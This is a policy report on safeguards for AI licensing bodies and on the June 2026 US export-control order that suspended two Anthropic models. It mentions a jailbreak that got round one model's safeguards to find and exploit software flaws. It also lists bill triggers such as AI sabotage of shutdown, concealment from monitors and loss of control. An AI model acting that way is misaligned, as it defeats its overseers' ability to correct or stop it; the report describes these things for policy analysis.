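# Safeguards to keep AI licensing bodies accountable and limited

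## What an AI licensing body decides and how that power can be misused

An AI licensing body is an authority whose permission a developer needs, in law or in practice, before training or releasing an AI model. The United States has long required similar permission for aircraft and medicines. A new type of airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Proposals to license AI mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. No federal law creates such a licence, but developers have needed the government's consent in practice (de facto licensing) since its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

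An AI licensing body can approve or refuse applications, delay them, or attach conditions, and it can treat some applicants differently from others. Officials can use this gatekeeping power for purposes unrelated to safety. People who want the government to have this power tend to acknowledge that risk. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, pairs a power to block dangerous models with safeguards against its misuse.

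### A licence and its alternatives

Licensing an activity makes it illegal for anyone without a licence. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, makes this point in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), using the example of a 1552 law in which the English Parliament required pubs to have licences in order to curb disorder. As a condition of the licence, publicans had to answer for how their customers behaved. An AI developer would likewise have to meet conditions, such as storing the model securely or continuing to test it, or lose the licence.

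Registration requires much less than licensing. A developer tells an office who it is and what it is building, and the office adds the entry to a list without judging whether the model is safe. Political documents often use the two terms interchangeably. The framework that the Office of Sen. Blumenthal published in September 2023 would have companies "register" with an oversight body, but it would make registration conditional on risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. The framework rightly calls this a licensing regime, because the body could refuse companies that don't meet those conditions.

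Disclosure rules require a developer to publish information but leave the decision to release with the developer. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are mostly disclosure rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as central to these laws.

Liability applies even later, when a court orders the developer to pay for harm someone has already suffered. The prospect of paying should make the developer careful beforehand. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers this approach inadequate for frontier AI and in some respects perverse, which is all the more worrying because society relies on the developers themselves to discover the risks.

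A licence differs from all of these because the applicant must wait if the office does nothing, whereas a developer that has registered or disclosed can go ahead. Several 2026 bills include an intermediate measure, which lets developers release a model without asking but gives officials an emergency power to stop it. If officials use that power often enough, a prudent developer will ask first, and the power will work as a licensing requirement in practice.

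### Where permission can apply

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides frontier model development into three stages that could each require a licence: assembling the hardware, training and deployment. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Alternatively, a single licence with conditions could cover the whole process.

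*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing process that borrows from the FAA's procedure for new aircraft types. Before training, the developer applies for an authorisation that sets out the model's details, a timetable, an estimate of how its capabilities will grow, and the safety and security measures. During training, the regulator specifies the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the results satisfy the requirements, the regulator issues a card with the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model. Almost every step calls for judgement. An official has to decide which requirements apply, what counts as an adequate experiment and how much checking is enough, and can use a technical reason to conceal a bad motive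 in any of these decisions.

A body that licenses only public release would miss much of what happens to a model beforehand. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies test and use models internally first, so the line between development and deployment is unclear. Some 2026 proposals therefore cover internal use. For example, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts a developer's own use of a model as deployment.

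A law can also apply to companies based on their size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Several proposals now combine a test for the model with a test for the company. The usual test for the model is training FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. ARI would cover developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, sets a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

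### From the 2023 hearing to the 2026 bills

The best-known early call for a licensing agency came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted by Brookings) and can revoke the licence. Microsoft's president soon made a similar proposal.

Two months later Anderljung and colleagues, a group from universities, think tanks and AI companies, developed the idea in more detail and more cautiously. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk.

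The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's open support for licensing in 2023 with a later federal government that feared overregulation and opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal continued to push for federal oversight with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market.

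The main proposals of 2026 are these:

- Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June) describes an agency that could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models.
- OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) (June) would require testing before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, but gives it no power to block.
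- The FRONTIER Act (July), according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), combines registration, disclosure and private verifiers with temporary orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The AI Kill Switch Act (July), in the account of the Office of Rep. Lieu, would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident.
- ARI's blueprint (August) has binding federal standards, government examiners and an emergency order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court.
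- A Senate draft (September), on which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported, joins a duty of care for AI firms to a power to block unsafe models.
- The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described in November, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to grant permits for work on advanced AI.
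- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, covered in December, would put government testers inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.
- The MONITOR Act (December) would forbid the release of an advanced model without approval.
- A revised FRONTIER Act, also before Congress by December, includes a power to block dangerous models but no binding federal safety standards.

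Strictly speaking, only the MONITOR Act and the Ban Superintelligence Act create a licence, though the SAFE AI Act comes close. OpenAI's plan reverses what Altman asked for in 2023. Even the MONITOR Act may change current practice less than it appears to. ARI reports that the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier releases, on criteria it has not specified, and Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise that practice.

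### Five kinds of misuse

A licensing body misuses its power by exercising it for someone's private or political advantage, or by stretching it beyond the limits the legislature intended. Refusing a safe model out of excessive caution is a mistake rather than misuse. Misuse takes five main forms.

1. Shutting out competitors on behalf of incumbents. The body adopts a security standard that two large developers drafted and already meet, and a start-up with an equally safe model runs out of money trying to comply.
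2. Rewarding allies and punishing critics. A developer that gave to the president's campaign gets its approval in a month, while a developer with a similar model, whose chief executive criticised the president on television, waits a year.
3. Trading approval for unrelated concessions. An official hints that a review will go smoothly once the developer agrees to build its next data centre in a particular state.
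4. Controlling what models say. The body classes a model's unflattering answers about the government's record as "manipulation" and holds the model back until the answers change.
5. Expanding or delaying without limit. A body that Congress created to check the three largest developers lowers its threshold until university laboratories need licences too, and then leaves their applications unanswered.

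These are hypotheticals, but the wording of real proposals makes some of them easier or harder. ARI includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must address. It is concerned with large-scale influence operations, especially foreign ones, but a hostile official could try to stretch the term to cover ordinary political speech. According to Wilkins, the Ban Superintelligence Act lets the head of the new department alone define "advanced" AI, with a threshold that can change. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows much less discretion. The responsible official may raise the thresholds by rule, which would drop smaller developers from coverage, but has no matching authority to lower them.

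The exclusion of competitors is studied as regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Capture doesn't require bribery. Wheeler describes a slow version at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcast licences began partly as a way to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry successfully pressed for weaker expectations until the licences mainly protected the businesses that held them. Licensees turned the economic power they gained from the licences into political power, which they used for their own benefit.

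Unlike a radio licence, approval of an AI model uses up nothing that a rival needs. A radio licence has to shut somebody out because two nearby stations can't share a frequency without interference. But expensive requirements can also reduce the number of AI developers, which is why Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller ones. A further weakness of AI licensing is that the federal government is short of expertise in machine learning, which, as Smith notes, is found in industry and academia. A licensing body would probably have to recruit from, and learn from, the companies whose applications it judges.

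### Seven safeguards and their gaps

There are seven main safeguards against these misuses. Published criteria are tests for approval that the body makes public before anyone applies. Capability-only grounds let the body base a refusal only on listed dangerous capabilities and how well the developer contains them, so it cannot refuse a license over the developer's politics or the model's views. The government cannot dismiss the heads of an independent agency at will or direct them in individual cases. A multistakeholder board gives groups such as industry, academia, civil society and government a say in running or advising the body. Judicial review lets a court examine a decision and set it aside. Publishing decisions with reasons lets rivals, journalists and legislators compare how the body treats different applicants. A sunset clause ends the law or the agency on a set date unless the legislature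 renews it.

No safeguard on the list deals with all five misuses, partly because different groups cause them. Politicians will usually be the source of favouritism, trades and pressure on speech. Incumbent firms stand to gain if competitors are excluded, and an agency left to itself may expand or act slowly even if no one outside wants it to.

Independence is the clearest example of a safeguard that can reduce one kind of misuse while making another more likely. A president who can't dismiss the head of the agency has less scope to punish a critic through it. But a president is also one of the few people with the power, and sometimes the motive, to stop the agency from favouring the biggest developers. Without that check, the applicants are the ones still in regular contact with the agency, so it can become less partisan and closer to industry at the same time.

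Limiting the grounds for refusal to a model's capabilities does little for a start-up that can't afford the capability tests. It does nothing for a developer whose application is left undecided, because the body doesn't need grounds for a refusal it never issues. If an official approves a licence in exchange for a data centre, judicial review is unlikely to correct the decision, because both sides got what they wanted and neither will want to sue. Publishing the reasons for the decision is also unlikely to expose the trade, because those reasons will mention only test results.

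Anthropic's framework has such a gap. One of its optional safeguards would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, or when the developer or an independent evaluator finds significant catastrophic risk. The agency could not act on its own assessment of risk, so officials would find it hard to invent a danger in order to punish a critic. But developers and the evaluators they hire would then make the decisive judgement about risk, and Anthropic itself warns that companies may shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

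## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The US government kept two Anthropic models off the market worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, with almost none of these seven safeguards in place. The Commerce Department acted through a private letter under export-control law, only ten days after the president had signed an executive order with a clause disclaiming mandatory licensing. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI held back a new model at the government's request.

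### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, traces the executive order of 2 June to that announcement. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release.

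The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model qualified and give the government access for up to 30 days before other outside partners received it. The developer and the government would then choose together which "trusted partners" got the model early. A separate section called for a clearinghouse in which government and industry would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

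Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits how officials may read section 3, but it does not remove any power they hold under other statutes. Elsewhere in the order, the president preserved each department's existing legal authority and stated that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Commerce could therefore still require a licence under export-control law, and a developer could not sue to enforce section 3(c).

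Few people seem to have expected this. On 9 June, three days before Commerce invoked an existing statute, an article in Just Security argued that the administration would need an existing or new statute to create a permit system lawfully, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt without plausible statutory backing.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for dangerous help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test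 Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it failed to comply. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed when it later sued for the government's records. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

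Anthropic wrote that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

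Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new frontier releases. It did not object to the power itself, but wanted the government to use it through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that weekend asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff talked to officials almost every day after the letter arrived, and on Monday senior staff went to the Commerce Department to negotiate a resolution.

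### Partial release and withdrawal

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes him as saying that all other requirements would stay in effect "until further notice". The government has published neither the names on the list nor its reasons for choosing them.

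This first release did not cover Fable 5, although Fable had the stronger safeguards. Officials allowed a few named users access to the less restricted model before they allowed the public access to the more restricted one. That makes sense if they were worried about who might get access. It also means the government was now choosing a company's customers as well as ruling on its product.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Beyond this fix, Anthropic had committed to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint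 research. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

Protect Democracy says Commerce lifted all the controls, while S&P Global (2026) calls the reversal partial. Mythos 5 may explain the difference. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which further partners could have that model, even though it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

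### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it offered only a preview to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI described the arrangement as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

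OpenAI did all of this voluntarily in form, but it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models in one evening. The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the two cases as proof that the voluntary programme was really a preapproval regime. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, came close to confirming this at a House hearing in July. A congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

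One order and a credible prospect of another were enough to create de facto licensing. A developer that agrees to wait also has no formal decision to challenge.

### Gold Eagle and the August framework

On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the executive order had called for. Officially, it collects reports of software vulnerabilities from different industries and ranks them for repair. The White House did not say which companies are taking part, on what terms, or what the programme's legal basis is.

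The government may also use Gold Eagle to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, summarises CNBC reporting that this approval is now required and identifies Gold Eagle as the channel. The White House maintains that participation is voluntary. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, so the details are uncertain, but their account fits what the government had already done with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6.

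Control over early access is easy to overlook because the public may get the model eventually. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical abuse in which the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. Early access to a model with strong hacking abilities also gives users time to find and fix their own security weaknesses before others can exploit them. Companies left off the list of trusted partners lose that time and may not know the list exists.

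The review framework was ready by its August deadline. On 3 August a White House official declined to describe its contents. The official acknowledged that they were unclassified but said the White House was not going to "broadcast them to everyone" (quoted by Protect Democracy). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

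Leading technology companies met officials at the White House the next day. Details that emerged afterwards suggested that the framework would exempt cheaper "open" models, which anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), and by September a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for the framework to be published. A large developer that has read the rules can plan its tests and launch date around them, while a start-up that hasn't must guess what they require and whether it is exempt.

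Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It requested the text, the participants, the legal authority and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), these revealed the framework only "very partly". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know. Around the start of November, the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

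In December 2026, then, the United States has a working system of permission for frontier models and no published rules for it.

### What an is-informed letter is and why lawyers doubted this one

Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an "is-informed" letter. Most export controls are public rules that set out when an exporter needs a licence. With an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often before it issued broader public restrictions. Secrecy is useful in those cases because a public warning might prompt the customer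 to stock up. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power.

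Lawyers raised several doubts about whether the provision fit the order. Most obviously, it concerns military intelligence in listed countries, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off a Canadian accountant or a British hospital. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

A more basic difficulty is that using a model may not count as exporting it. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, without receiving the model's code or weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work). BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export unless technology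 or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that a bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks that power now.

The government could reply that access to a model may give away the technology behind it, because a foreign laboratory can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do it. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished copy of ordinary software in the United States as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

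It is also unclear what the controlled "technology" was. The regulations define the word as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers from a model could qualify if they contained such information. But Lutnick's order covered the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

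The letter may still have been lawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, gives the government's best general argument, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers.

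### A security measure or a punishment

The case for the order starts with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added. If someone bypassed those safeguards, anyone with an account might gain abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The warnings came from Amazon and other companies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, and the administration says Anthropic did not respond to them seriously. An official who believed these claims would have reason to act before the weekend.

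Later events are also consistent with a safety concern. Anthropic improved the safeguard, CAISI's researchers tested it, and the government withdrew the order. The government also restrained OpenAI while the order was in force, which would be strange if its only aim had been to hurt Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

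Anthropic's account of the technical facts is harder to reconcile with an emergency. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, Chinese military intelligence could still use a Chinese model to do anything that shutting down Fable 5 prevented. Anthropic also reports that CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it less clear why the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and CAISI's findings are not public.

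Critics who suspected retaliation pointed to a dispute in the months before the order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic is fighting that designation in a separate lawsuit. Commerce then singled out Anthropic's models without explaining why other companies' models were different. The commitments Anthropic made before the withdrawal all concern testing and security. Even if approval depended on them, none is an unrelated concession.

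OpenAI's experience is of limited use as a comparison. OpenAI received a request and cleared its review in 12 days, while Anthropic received an order with threats of prosecution. The difference might reflect hostility to Anthropic, but it might equally reflect timing. Anthropic's model had already been released to the public and OpenAI's had not, and OpenAI had just seen the possible consequences of refusing.

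The public record doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but it does support the finding that it was arbitrary. Arbitrariness is much easier to establish and doesn't depend on motive, since officials acting in good faith would still have been making up the rules as they went. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. It added that the government's bad relations with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a disliked company. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly concluded that the country has no standard way to evaluate a frontier model's security and no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem.

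### The missing evidence

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with 12 questions. Their letter, the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), in effect lists the documents that could show why the government acted.

The most valuable evidence would be a technical evaluation completed before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. If officials had tested the jailbreak and found that it unlocked abilities unavailable elsewhere, the security explanation would be much stronger. If they had only Amazon's report, the order would look rash at best. The House members also asked whether Commerce had evaluated every model against the same standard. If it had run the same test on GPT-5.5, got the same result and left that model alone, retaliation would be difficult to rule out.

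Records of the first contacts would also help. The administration complained that Anthropic did not take the warnings seriously, which implies that somebody gave the company a chance to respond. The House members asked when that happened, through what channel and with what evidence. They also asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the order and who would decide. Conditions written down on 12 June and met on 30 June would suggest a safety review, while conditions that were expanded during the negotiations would suggest bargaining.

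Little of this is public, partly because Lutnick used is-informed letters, which are confidential. The wording of his two letters became known only because journalists obtained copies. Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review and did not require one, so the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, may have left no record of agreeing or objecting. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and relied on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He referred members' questions about the analysis to CAISI.

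CAISI may no longer be able to settle the question in public. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The test that will determine which models are covered is classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a working jailbreak would help attackers. But without publishing any prompts, Commerce could have explained the kind of threat it saw, what a developer must do to remove it and whether other models shared it, as Just Security suggested in June.

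### The episode against the seven safeguards

- Published criteria: the government had none on 12 June, and it has withheld the framework it finished in August.
- Capability-only grounds: Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, but no rule confined him to a list of dangerous capabilities.
- Independent agency: a cabinet secretary who serves at the president's pleasure signed both letters.
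- Multistakeholder board: no outside board advised on the order, and Commerce did not seek the views of other departments through a formal review.
- Judicial review: a customer sued, but export-control decisions are exempt from much of the ordinary court review of agency action.
- Published decisions: Commerce published neither letter, and the public learned their contents from the press.
- Sunset clause: the controls had no end date, and Lutnick could have kept them in force indefinitely.

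## Choosing how much power the body gets

Anyone drafting a licensing law must first decide whether the body may refuse a model. Proposals range from a body that only gives advice to one that can keep any frontier model off the market. To compare them, suppose a large developer plans to release a model on 1 March. The model normally refuses to help anyone make a dangerous virus, but government testers get round its safeguards in an afternoon. The developer thinks the weakness is minor and wants to go ahead.

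### Advice without a veto

Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, CAISI would test the model before release and recommend fixes. The developer would still decide whether to release it, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. In the example, the developer could publish the testers' results, say why it disagrees with them and release the model on 1 March as planned.

OpenAI also wants Congress to set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. An official therefore couldn't punish a company by delaying its application. But an administration that disliked testing could understaff CAISI so that it missed its deadlines, and every model would be released untested. Compulsory testing also wouldn't begin until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI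 gives no date for that.

Officials without a veto have little to offer in return for favours and can't keep a competitor or a critic off the market. They could still hurt a critic with an unfairly harsh evaluation, because the developer has to publish the findings and CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer whose evaluation is slow might lose its government customers even while it sells to everyone else. The main remaining danger is that a developer is wrong about its own model.

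OpenAI has an obvious interest in leaving the final decision to developers, but its position has moved a little since June. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He did not propose letting the government block a model, but he expected OpenAI to support serious bills even if it would have designed them differently.

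### Oversight of the whole developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would have the body oversee companies instead of individual models. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whatever models it builds. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

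They chose spending because the size of a training run is a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in that year's California bill. Some dangers don't come from any particular model, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems or a foreign government stealing the design of a powerful algorithm.

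Deciding whom the law covers leaves open how much power the body gets. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe duties ranging from disclosure to the site licences and continuous inspections used for nuclear power plants. They don't choose among these duties, partly because the two may disagree. In the example, the regulator might know long before 1 March how the developer tests its safeguards, but it could stop the release only if the law separately gave it that power.

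A high spending threshold exempts start-ups, so it gives incumbents less help in shutting out competitors. But it could make favouritism easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and a rule that covers so few can come close to singling one out. An official who is allowed to examine a company's staffing, security and management also has many possible grounds for finding fault.

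The approach misses dangerous models from smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they would have no very good answer if such models became common. They doubt that strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would work without close cooperation between countries, and such limits would also threaten personal liberty.

### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require the developer of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over its code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill differs from aviation-style approval because it contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although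 Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it did.

The testing leads to a formal report, but the bill doesn't let the department refuse a model because of what its testers found. In the example, the department would learn that the safeguards are weak and tell the developer, which could still release the model.

In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI also reads the bill as requiring disclosure before deployment. MIRI, a research institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone on Earth, supports the bill but regrets that the requirement doesn't begin before training or internal use. A company could therefore run a dangerous model on its own computers without the government knowing.

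Officials could still use the bill to delay a release, because it sets no deadline for the tests and does not define what it means to "participate" in the programme. A hostile Energy Secretary could keep asking for more material and treat the developer as non-compliant until all of it arrived, or insist that participation includes waiting for the results. The Secretary would have to stretch the text to do this, but the delay would be enough to punish a critic or extract a concession. Small companies would have less protection than under a spending threshold, since the bill also covers anyone who substantially modifies a large model for commercial use.

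The Secretary can't change which systems the bill covers unless Congress passes a joint resolution approving the change. But the bill also requires proposals that could lead to broader powers. Within 360 days, the Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. The programme must also propose ways to manage superintelligence, and the bill mentions nationalisation as one of them.

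### An emergency stop

The AI Kill Switch Act lets developers decide whether to release a model and lets the government intervene afterwards. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. OpenAI had disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models days earlier, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

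The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to cut off users or shut a model down, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, none of which counts if it happens during structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
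- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

In the example, the model would go on sale on 1 March and the Secretary could do nothing about its weak safeguards. If someone then used it to make the virus, the Secretary would probably have to wait until ten people had died. Even then, the developer's lawyers might argue that the user, not the model, had caused the deaths. An order also can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The power is much better suited to a system that begins to misbehave by itself, because the early signs would count as an incident even if they were harmless.

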